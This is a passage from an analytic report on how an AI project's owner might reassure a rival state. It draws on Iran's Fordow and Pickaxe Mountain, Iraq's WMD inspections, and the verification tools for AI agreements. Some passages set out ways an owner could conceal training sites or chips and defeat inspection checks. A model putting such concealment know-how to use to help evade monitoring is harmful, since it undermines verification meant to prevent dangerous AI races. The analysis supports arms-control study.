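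An owner whose project is a threat also expects an attack and wants its work to survive, so the rival can't test the explanation by finding out whether the owner is afraid. A stolen record of leaders worrying about air strikes would fit either a threatening owner or a harmless one. The rival can learn more from whether the owner announced the site before anyone found it, whether the evidence supports its account of the dates, and whether the site suits its stated purpose. Even then, a rival that has made threats may underestimate how frightening they were, and so underestimate how likely a harmless owner would be to hide its project.

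### Fordow

Iran built the Fordow enrichment plant in a tunnel under a mountain, on a military site near Qom. It was a backup for the plant at Natanz rather than a replacement, though some of its equipment came from Natanz. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in a letter on September 21, 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the plant publicly and called it inconsistent with a peaceful program, as Crail recounts in *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

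Inspectors visited in late October, and Iran let them into every part of the plant. They found room for about 3,000 centrifuges, with pipes and cables in place but none of the machines installed yet. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) quotes Iran's explanation that military threats had grown and Natanz was among the targets, so the nuclear authorities had asked for one of several protected "contingency centers" where enrichment could continue after an attack. Iran said it assigned them the site and began work on the plant in the second half of 2007.

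The dates cast doubt on Iran's account. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and other governments told the IAEA that design work on the plant had started in 2006. Fordow was also an odd size. Iran called it a pilot plant, but it was larger than the existing pilot plant, which had room for about 1,000 centrifuges, and much smaller than the commercial plant at Natanz, which was meant to hold about 50,000. American officials thought Fordow could produce enough material for one or two bombs a year. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* dismissed the fear of attack as the latest version of an old excuse for secrecy.

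Some of the evidence favored Iran. A diplomat told Crail that the centrifuges at Fordow would stand in groups of about 190, compared with 164 at Natanz. Iranian officials said they had changed the number to fit the tunnel, which suggests that the tunnel had not been planned for enrichment. That would support Iran's account of how the site began, but it is weak evidence of what Iran meant to do with the plant.

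The two sides also disagreed about whether Iran had broken a rule. The IAEA said Iran had to declare a plant as soon as it decided to build one. Iran claimed to be following an older rule that required notice only six months before a plant started operating, and it did not plan to start Fordow until 2011. An owner can therefore believe, or at least argue, that it has disclosed everything it had to.

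After the visit, the IAEA confirmed that the plant matched the design Iran had given it. But the agency wrote that the disclosure had reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants under construction. Iran said it had none. Complete access to Fordow could not remove this doubt, because the inspectors were now worried about what Iran might be hiding elsewhere. In November 2009 the agency's board called on Iran to stop building the plant, by 25 votes to 3. China and Russia, which had been reluctant to punish Iran further, voted with the majority.

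No attack followed for more than 15 years. Then, in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be active, one at Fordow and two at Natanz, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). It is hard to know how much Fordow's secret beginnings contributed to the decision to attack, because the attackers also hit Natanz, which they had known about since 2002, and by 2025 they were worried about a large stock of enriched uranium that Iran did not have in 2009.

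### Where the uranium went

That uranium was easier to move than the plants. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% when the war began, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. On June 9, 2025, four days before the first strikes, a satellite photographed a truck with 18 blue containers entering a tunnel at Isfahan. Associated Press' *Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is Still at the Isfahan Site* (2026) reports that the containers probably held highly enriched uranium and are probably still there. The National reports that shortly before the war, the IAEA tracked a convoy that it thought was taking a substantial amount out of Fordow.

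President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. But in March 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that a little over 200 kilograms of enriched uranium had been in the Isfahan tunnels at the last inspection, that there was also some at Natanz, and that the bombing may have destroyed some of the rest. Nobody watching Isfahan had since seen signs that the uranium had been moved. In April Grossi called this "our best estimate," because inspectors had not been able to go in and check their seals.

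The estimate has become less certain. Before June 2025 the inspectors were at Iranian sites almost every day, but Iran has not let them return to any of the bombed ones. In November 2026 the IAEA said it had lost track of the uranium for more than a year and could not rule out that Iran had diverted it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان*. A failure to verify is not evidence of diversion, as Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* points out, but a frightened rival may treat it as evidence.

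Declaring a site does little to reassure a rival that cannot visit it. Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).

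The worked example gives an attack a 0.8 chance of removing the threat and leaves out what happens afterward. In Iran, the attackers destroyed the plants they could see, but they could no longer see much of what remained, and Iran had a stronger reason to hide things. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again, citing its nuclear program as one of their reasons.

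### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran has spent about six years digging beneath Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. Norman, Peled and Ward (2026) report in *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* that Iran first planned the site to replace a centrifuge assembly building that saboteurs damaged in 2020. They also report that Israeli intelligence thinks Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the June 2025 war. The IAEA has never had access to the site. In 2021 Iran said it intended to carry out nuclear activities there, but it has told the agency nothing more about the site's purpose.

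Trump said in July 2026 that the United States would soon hit the area very heavily. By early September it apparently had not, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026). That month the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published Bermudez's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), a study of six years of satellite photographs. The study found more construction in 2026 than at any earlier time. Workers had paved roads and reinforced the tunnel entrances. But CSIS could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim about centrifuges, and it saw no sign of uranium enrichment at the site.

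A year earlier, CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity in Iran* had given at least three possible explanations for the digging. Iran might have been finishing the assembly plant it had announced, for example, or adding other nuclear work. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that satellite pictures could not settle the question and that inspectors should come and look, but his government was keeping them out at the time.

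The mountain may be protecting the site. CSIS thinks that even the largest American bunker-busting bomb might not destroy it completely. Neither war has touched it, though the United States may have had more urgent targets. Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* summarizes a CNN report that, four days before the 2026 war, the Pentagon ordered emergency repairs to an underground test site in New Mexico. Three people told CNN that the planned test was connected to the war, citing the need for a way to attack Iran's deepest facilities. If so, digging has given Iran time while its rivals work on a way to reach the site.

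### Finding a relocated AI project

Like Iran's uranium, a trained AI model's weights are easy to carry, and the owner can also copy them. An AI project's chips and their power supply are much harder to move unseen.

Teague and colleagues examined the most exotic possibility, a training site of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The chips would draw about 70 of the site's 150 megawatts, and denser hardware might raise the total to 200. Power and cooling would not be serious obstacles, since submarine cables already carry more than that and seawater absorbs heat well. The site would need about 75 to 100 sealed capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Nobody has built anything close to this size underwater. Microsoft's best-known undersea experiment, off Orkney, Scotland, ran 864 servers on 0.24 megawatts from 2018 to 2020.

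Repairs are the main difficulty. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Many common repairs must be done by hand, such as reseating a network connector or cleaning a fiber. Microsoft's undersea servers failed at only about an eighth of the usual rate, but technicians couldn't repair any of them until they raised the capsule. The nitrogen inside also would not prevent failures in the optical links that large training runs depend on. A rich state could still install many spare parts and accept long delays.

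A rival would have the best chance of finding such a site during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables this site would need. Outsiders can track these ships' movements. Only a few shipyards can make the capsules. Once the site was running, frequent repairs would bring ships back to the same spot. Satellites would probably not detect the site's heat in most coastal waters. Its transformers would hum, but an underwater microphone would usually have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to pick up the sound, and ships and wind farms make similar sounds. A sonar survey could identify the site, though the owner might well notice the survey.

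Teague and colleagues conclude that an undersea site is possible but unlikely. They expect an underground site to be much easier to maintain, and an ordinary-looking industrial building easier still. This ranking is a judgment, because they analyze detection closely only for undersea sites. They think an owner could build the land sites with less risk of detection, though the finished sites may be easier to find.

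| Site | What a rival might see | What would stay in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea | Cable ships, work at shipyards, repeated repair visits | Whether an object on the seabed is a data center |
| Underground | Years of digging, new roads, reinforced entrances | What the owner has put inside |
| Industrial building | The building, and its cooling and power equipment if the site is large | Whether it holds AI chips |

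An undersea site would be especially hard to explain if a rival found it. It costs so much and works so poorly that Teague and colleagues think it would make sense only for an owner whose main aim was concealment. If 10% of threatening owners and only 0.5% of harmless ones would build such a site, finding one would raise the rival's estimate of the probability that the owner is threatening from 0.30 to 0.90. The rival might then be able to sabotage the site fairly easily without being blamed. Investigators have had great difficulty establishing who was responsible for the deliberate explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022.

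Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data center would take three to five times as long to build underground, so a two-year project would take six to ten years. That would give saboteurs years to interfere with construction. They put the total cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars and note that the owner would struggle to enlarge the site later. These estimates are for the world's largest supercomputers, and a 150-megawatt site should be quicker and cheaper to build. The high estimates also support their argument for MAIM, which works only if owners cannot escape sabotage by building underground.

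### Moving in the open

An owner that announces its move does not have to explain why it moved in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to put large data centers in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would not endanger cities. Under their proposal, the owner does not hide or fortify the site, so it stays exposed to sabotage, as MAIM requires.

Another open move is to build abroad. In May 2025 Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes what the United States might risk by doing so:

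- Spies or insiders could steal model weights or chips, or tamper with the systems.
- The host government could use its own laws to demand data or change how the site operates.
- The host could gain leverage over American decisions, because moving the site again would be expensive.
- An enemy could attack the site, and no agreement with the host can guarantee its safety.

Brookings' main example of physical danger is Iran's March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. The strikes damaged the buildings, cut off power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Stronger buildings and air defenses cost money and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. Theft is also harder to prevent abroad. Lawfare notes that American regulators have no jurisdiction over foreign data centers and that the United States has fewer tools to protect them.

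Brookings is concerned with American security rather than with reassuring rivals, and it does not conclude that these risks rule out foreign sites. A rival might welcome some of the same risks. A host that could inspect the site or cut off its electricity might stop the owner from using it for a sudden breakout, and weaker security would let the rival's spies see more. But the host's powers would reassure a rival only if it trusted the host to use them against the owner. China might trust a neutral host to do so, but probably not a close American ally. The owner could also copy the model and take it home.

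A foreign site might also help deter an attack, since the rival would have to bomb a third country. But Iran hit data centers in two countries while at war with the United States, so an owner shouldn't rely on this.

### Whether vulnerability reassures

A remote site instead lowers the cost of an attack, because the rival risks less retaliation and condemnation if fewer civilians would die. Suppose the move cuts that cost from 20 to 15. The threshold for attacking falls from 0.25 to about 0.19, so an owner that was safe when the rival's belief was 0.22 is now in danger.

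Exposure could make up for this if threatening owners were less willing to accept it than harmless ones. If every harmless owner agreed to a remote site, the requirement would have to deter about 139 of the 300 threatening owners to bring the rival's belief down to the new threshold, compared with about 67 for the old one. It might deter enough of them if they expected sabotage just before they finished, when they would have the most to lose.

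Moving a project to a remote site may not reassure rivals, even if they can easily watch and attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that proposed MAIM, describes a hypothetical American effort to build superintelligence in a desert compound. The compound would be easy to watch by satellite and hit with missiles, yet according to the paper the project would alarm China because its purpose would be to win a monopoly. The paper recommends remote sites mainly to protect cities if an attack happens, which they could do without making an attack any less likely.

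Vulnerability probably helps more by letting the rival wait. In the earlier example, a rival with a 50% chance of catching a breakout in time did better to wait at any belief below 0.40, provided a later attack would work as well as one today. A rival with a belief of 0.30 would therefore wait. But if the owner starts moving the project into a mountain, where an attack would have only a 0.2 chance of success, a later attack would avert an expected loss of 20 while causing the rival a loss of 20, so the rival gains nothing by keeping that option. Its threshold for attacking drops back to 0.25, and it attacks before the move is complete, even though its opinion of the owner has not changed.

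Announcing a move to a fortified site gives the rival years of warning in which to strike, while keeping the move secret risks making the rival much more suspicious if it finds out. Moving openly to another exposed site avoids both problems but gives the owner no protection if the rival attacks anyway.

Even an owner that leaves its project exposed may face rumors that it is digging. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such rumors alone could frighten rivals, and they propose formal understandings that states will not fortify their data centers. Satellites could help check such a promise, because large excavations are hard to miss. But, as at Pickaxe Mountain, they could not show a rival what was inside an existing tunnel.

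## Letting the rival inspect

Inspectors can go inside a tunnel or data center, while a satellite can photograph only the entrance or roof. An owner that admits inspectors can give them access to its chips, records and staff, which should be the most direct way to prove that a partial measure is real. But inspectors can only check places they know about, and they may learn how to attack the project.

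### Known sites and unknown sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the rival's task into two parts. The rival has to confirm that the owner uses its declared computing power only as it claims, and that the owner has no undeclared data centers or large collections of scattered chips that could do forbidden work. The paper considers only work that takes thousands of chips several months, so it does not cover a secret project with a few hundred chips.

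At a declared site, inspectors can use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The owner logs what its chips do, and inspectors check the logs. The owner has to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Suppose an agreement forbids the 29-day training run from the earlier example, which uses about 69 million chip-hours on 100,000 chips. Those chips supply 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for at least 92% of them to rule out a forbidden run. If training became ten times more efficient, they would have to account for more than 99%.

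Undeclared sites are harder to inspect because the rival may not know they exist. Every known site could pass inspection while the forbidden work went on elsewhere, and outsiders struggle to spot sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret sites. Tracking chips would also help detect a training run spread over many small data centers.

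But even a good count can miss enough chips to matter. If an owner has a million chips and inspectors trace 99% of them, the untraced 10,000 could still finish the forbidden run in 289 days. The owner may also have hidden chips before the counting began.

### Which tools are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, summarized in the table. They think that any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

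| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they do, for confidential checking later | Simple versions are common, but versions that could withstand a state need more research | The rival may not trust the chips' makers, and the owner may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data moving between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
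| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers rerun samples of it | Needs more research, and computers that both sides trust | The owner could design code or data to fool the checks |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations privately | Ready | Depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready | Staff may lie successfully |
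| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and setting up cameras, but that most of the other tools they studied need years of research. One of the more promising is a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor attached to an AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control its connections to other chips. A protective case could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

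They are less hopeful about rerunning samples of the owner's work, because that requires a data center that both sides trust to keep secrets. They also think a determined state could disguise its work from inspectors who see only rough measurements such as power use.

Several weak layers could add up to a strong one if they failed for different reasons. If each of the six independently had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. The three that rely on people, which are the closest to ready, would have a 66% chance. But they are probably not independent, because a small, loyal team that can lie to interviewers is also unlikely to contain a whistleblower.

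Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. Still, they expect that owners can get around the chip and device layers until research advances considerably. For now, an owner that wants to reassure a rival would have to rely mostly on visits, cameras and interviews, which are the methods most likely to expose its other secrets.

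### Why opening up can be dangerous

States could save a lot of money and reduce the risk of war by agreeing to limit their weapons, and they could prove that they were complying by opening their territory to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they so seldom do. In their model, an owner can arm secretly or accept a deal, and a rival can offer concessions or respond with an attack or an arms race. A deal that includes inspections has to meet two conditions:

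- **Transparency:** inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that the owner prefers to comply.
- **Security:** inspectors must not learn so much that the rival would rather use the information against the owner than keep the deal.

Coe and Vaynman express the transparency condition as an inequality, which in slightly simplified notation is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the owner's temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that arming succeeds in a given period, G is how much better off the owner would be armed than caught, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what the owner risks losing. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding a conflict, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded.

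With the invented values S = 4, G = 12, k = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, an owner with a 10% chance of success each period will comply if inspectors have at least a 16% chance of catching it. If the owner's chance of success doubles to 20%, the inspectors need at least a 43% chance. An owner that can arm faster therefore has to accept closer inspection.

The security condition limits how closely a rival can inspect. In the earlier worked example, the rival would attack because its belief in the threat was 0.42, above its threshold of 0.25. Suppose that more access helps inspectors find hidden sites but also shows the rival where the project is vulnerable. Limited access cuts the cost of an attack from 20 to 15 and raises its chance of success from 0.80 to 0.85. Broad access changes these to 10 and 0.90, and unlimited access to 6 and 0.95. As before, every threatening owner has a hidden site and no harmless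 owner does.

| Access | Chance of finding a hidden site | Belief if inspectors find none | Threshold if they learn nothing else | Threshold if they also learn how to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Limited | 30% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Broad | 60% | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 90% | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Giving inspectors broad access is enough to prevent an attack, unless they also learn how to attack. In that case no level of access prevents one, even though inspections make the rival much less suspicious. A harmless owner that expected this would keep the inspectors out, and the rival might then take the refusal as evidence of guilt.

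Coe and Vaynman find that without the security problem, some deal is always possible, however much the owner would gain by cheating. If inspectors could see everything, the rival would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse placed to respond than if it had never made the deal. This is a reply to the pessimist's argument that an owner cannot reassure a rival with a step it can later undo. But their model assumes that little arming happens in any one period, which may not hold for a sudden burst of automated AI research.

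### When states have accepted inspection

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how much spies could see. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals could count them without inspectors. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and checking the factories would have required visits. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how badly prepared it was for war.

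The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem when they negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections of nearly any missile site at any time, then realized it couldn't safely accept them itself. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that part of the difficulty was that the banned Soviet SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage. American negotiators settled for closely inspecting a single Soviet factory, where a sensor could determine whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew the Soviets could still hide some violations, but judged that they could detect enough.

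An AI developer would like a similar sensor for its data centers, but a safe model and a dangerous one can run on the same chips and may differ only in their weights. The sensor would therefore have to examine the weights, which are what the owner most wants to keep secret.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses two scales from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to compare AI with older technologies. One measures how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and the other measures how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely integrated.

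| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles in silos: satellites could check limits | Warships: spies could check limits |
| **Military use is hard to recognize** | Uranium enrichment: many states accepted intrusive inspections | Biotechnology: no standing system of international inspection |

AI software belongs in the bottom right corner. The same model may write advertisements, plan military supplies and improve its successor, and inspectors might need to see its inner workings to know which it was doing. Large data centers are easier to recognize because they need many chips and a lot of power and cooling. Daley therefore puts them between missile silos and biotechnology. But one data center may serve private customers, spy agencies and the armed forces, so inspectors checking a training run could learn how fast the owner can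 mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

An owner could make inspection safer by keeping the feared project at a site used for nothing else. Inspectors could then look closely without seeing intelligence or military work. The rival might still ask where the other work had moved and whether part of the feared project had moved with it.

### Iraq destroys its weapons and its proof

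Inspections can go badly even when the inspected country has given up its weapons, as happened in Iraq. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometers. Economic sanctions would stay in place until it complied. The IAEA inspected the nuclear program, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled the rest. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that uses captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, describes what happened next from the Iraqi side.

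Saddam at first wanted to resume work on a bomb but soon decided to avoid another war. Even so, on the advice of his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, Iraq declared only what it thought the inspectors already knew. In late June 1991 Iraqi guards blocked an IAEA team from two sites and fired shots over the inspectors' heads, but the team still got video of hidden uranium enrichment equipment. Senior Iraqi officials later told the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that this confrontation led Iraq to destroy the weapons it had been hiding.

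Iraq destroyed the weapons in secret that summer, along with most of the records that could have proved it. At one centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica free of uranium traces. The regime expected to satisfy the inspectors quickly because there would be nothing left to find. But inspectors knew from other evidence that some weapons had existed, and Iraq could no longer show what had happened to them.

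In 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping this would end the sanctions, but the sanctions remained. In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors and American intelligence about programs Iraq had denied, including biological weapons it had loaded into missile warheads. Iraqi officials hurriedly packed documents, photographs and microfilm into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted to inspectors that they should look there.

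The CIA later concluded that this was a genuine attempt to come clean, though Iraq conveniently blamed Kamil. At the time, however, the documents showed how much Iraq had successfully hidden, so Western governments suspected that it was hiding more. UNSCOM began investigating the concealment itself and asked to visit Saddam's palaces and security offices. Iraq restricted its inspectors, then announced in August 1998 that it would stop cooperating. The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

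By 2002 American agencies believed Iraq still had secret weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman point out that this belief rested mostly on presumption. The agencies knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so they didn't expect to see direct evidence. Like the nearly certain rival in the earlier example, they would have learned little from a search that found nothing.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. Their leader, Hans Blix, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi search for evidence. The inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometers. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. In 2004, Charles Duelfer, the Iraq Survey Group's chief adviser, told the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear program after the Gulf War, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

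The Iraq Survey Group judged that Saddam intended to resume making chemical weapons once sanctions ended and conditions allowed. As with Iran, whether a rival should have felt reassured depended on whether it was worried about present or future weapons.

### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

Lake's explanation, once the usual one, is that Saddam wanted Iran and rebels at home to think he might still be armed. The Iraq Survey Group found that senior Iraqi officials did regard Iran as their main enemy in the region. But Coe and Vaynman, relying on a study by Gregory Koblentz, say the evidence contradicts the idea that Iraq kept its disarmament ambiguous to deter Iran. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support for that idea either.

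Coe and Vaynman think Saddam feared for his regime and his life. The office that hid the weapons programs also handled his personal security, so inspectors who investigated the hiding would also learn how he was protected. He lived in palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its people on inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Almost all the inspections that Iraq blocked involved palaces, security offices or similar sites.

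*Sanctions with Inspectors* gives more weight to Saddam's doubt that cooperation would ever end the sanctions. In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." If sanctions would continue either way, letting inspectors see more had drawbacks and no benefit.

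The Iraqi government also had trouble controlling its own officials. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that leaders couldn't decide how much to reveal, because both admissions and denials seemed likely to prolong the sanctions, and couldn't rely on subordinates to carry out their decisions. Officials still behaved as if they were hiding something after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's page about a seminar she gave, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*. The same could happen if engineers at an AI company secretly kept a model that their government had promised to delete.

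These explanations fit different years. In 1991 Iraq was hiding real equipment and documents, so its obstruction that year needs no special explanation. Fear of exposing Saddam best explains the fights over palaces and security offices from 1996 on. Doubt about sanctions helps explain why Iraq revealed so little before 1995 and why it stopped cooperating in 1998, but *Sanctions with Inspectors* concedes that this doubt doesn't explain why Saddam let inspectors return in 2002.

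American officials mostly missed all this. The National Security Archive (2012) obtained a CIA review that faulted the agency's analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behavior "through an Iraqi prism." The analysts saw obstruction and assumed Iraq was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman believe that sufficiently intrusive, permanent inspections would have satisfied the United States and avoided the war, if they had been safe for Saddam. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group later searched the country thoroughly at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Even then, RFE/RL reported, Duelfer could not definitively answer some questions about leftover stocks, though he judged that there were none. Better inspections might not have mattered by 2003. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, President Bush privately said that American forces would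 go in even if Saddam left.

An owner can still avoid some of Iraq's mistakes. If it scraps chips, it should let inspectors watch and record the serial numbers, because even a truthful account is hard to believe once the evidence is gone. It should also ask what the rival will do in return for access, and be wary if the answer keeps changing.

### Three inspections or seven

Even when both sides accept inspections in principle, they may disagree about how many are enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, notes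 that each government's number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, not a technical calculation. The Soviet government also had to worry about spying. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Suppose there are 50 suspicious tremors a year, one of them from a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. In the earlier example, a rival with a belief of 0.278 needed about a 14% chance of detection, so seven visits would be just enough. If its belief were 0.42, it would need about a 55% chance, or 28 visits. Inspectors could do much better by visiting the most suspicious tremors first, but the number of visits they need would still depend on how suspicious their government already is.

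Technology could help inspectors learn more from fewer visits. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can also make inspections more dangerous to the state that accepts them, because information that shows compliance may give the other side a military advantage. Daley applies this argument to limits on AI itself. In his example, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A record of when chips were busy could show that neither side was cheating. But an AI system that combined this record with power data, satellite images and job advertisements might also work out how often a lab ran experiments and when its next model would be ready. The rival could keep the record and examine it again years later with better AI.

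Daley expects this to create a feedback loop. An owner that fears what the rival might infer will share less data, leaving the rival less certain that the owner is complying. Opponents of the deal in the rival's government can then demand more access, which makes the owner more afraid of spying. Better analysis helps the rival catch cheating, but it may also make a deal harder to reach.

The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that the loop will always prevent an agreement. Spy satellites could also help a state choose targets, yet Coe and Vaynman credit them with making possible the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles, in the 1970s. The satellites let each side count the other's missile silos without asking for access. AI analysis might do the same for large data centers, but it would be less likely to help a rival check the work inside them, which would require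 the owner's records.

Daley's example also assumes that both sides want to avoid being surprised. An owner that expects a short lead in AI to become permanent would gain little from exchanging warnings and might lose its advantage. Rivals fear this kind of owner most, and an owner's willingness to negotiate limited monitoring may help them judge whether they face one.

### Checks that protect secrets

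Engineers are working on ways for a rival to confirm a claim without seeing the information behind it. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A project's owner might use one to prove that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, without showing the model, data or code.

A related method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only software both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart suggest using one to test a model for dangerous abilities. The rival would receive the test results but not the weights, and the system could confirm that the tested model was the one the owner was training or using. They expect basic versions soon but doubt that existing chips could resist a well-equipped state.

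If privacy were perfect in the earlier table, inspectors would learn nothing else, so the threshold would stay at 0.25 and broad access would prevent an attack. Daley wants designers to aim for "filterability", meaning that the owner can check what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state across a whole agreement.

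The two sides could also give full access to a neutral inspector, who would report only whether the owner was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off in principle. In practice, the owner has to trust that the rival's spies haven't joined the inspection team, as the CIA did in Iraq, and the rival has to trust that the inspector will report any cheating it finds.

Some doubts would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. Checking one data center would not reveal whether there are others that nobody has declared. Baker and colleagues also warn that a rule can be easy to verify and still fail to control the danger. An owner could stay below a limit on training and then make its model more capable by letting it reason for longer on each problem. The check would also have to be quick, because detecting a forbidden model after its owner had finished and copied it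 would be too late.

Checking declared sites can still help. In the worked example, 270 of the 970 owners that took the partial measure were threatening. Suppose half of those 270 would do their forbidden work at a declared site and half at a hidden one. Perfect checks would expose the 135 at declared sites, and the rival's belief that any given owner among the remaining 835 is threatening would fall from 0.278 to 0.16, low enough to prevent an attack. But if the threatening owners learned about the checks in advance, all 270 might use hidden sites, and the belief would stay at 0.278.

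But hiding slows a threatening owner down. If inspectors force it to use 10,000 hidden chips instead of 100,000 declared ones, the rival gains about 260 days in which an informant could come forward or a missing shipment of chips could turn up.

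## Shutting the project down completely

Inspecting declared sites can push a cheating owner to hide its work elsewhere, and the rival then has to search for it. An owner that stops its project hopes to make most of that search unnecessary. In the worked example, a full shutdown lowered the probability the rival assigned to the threat from 0.30 to 0.04, while the partial measure lowered it only to 0.278. That result assumed that few threatening owners would agree to shut down and that the rival could see the project had really ended.

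### Why a shutdown should be easier to believe

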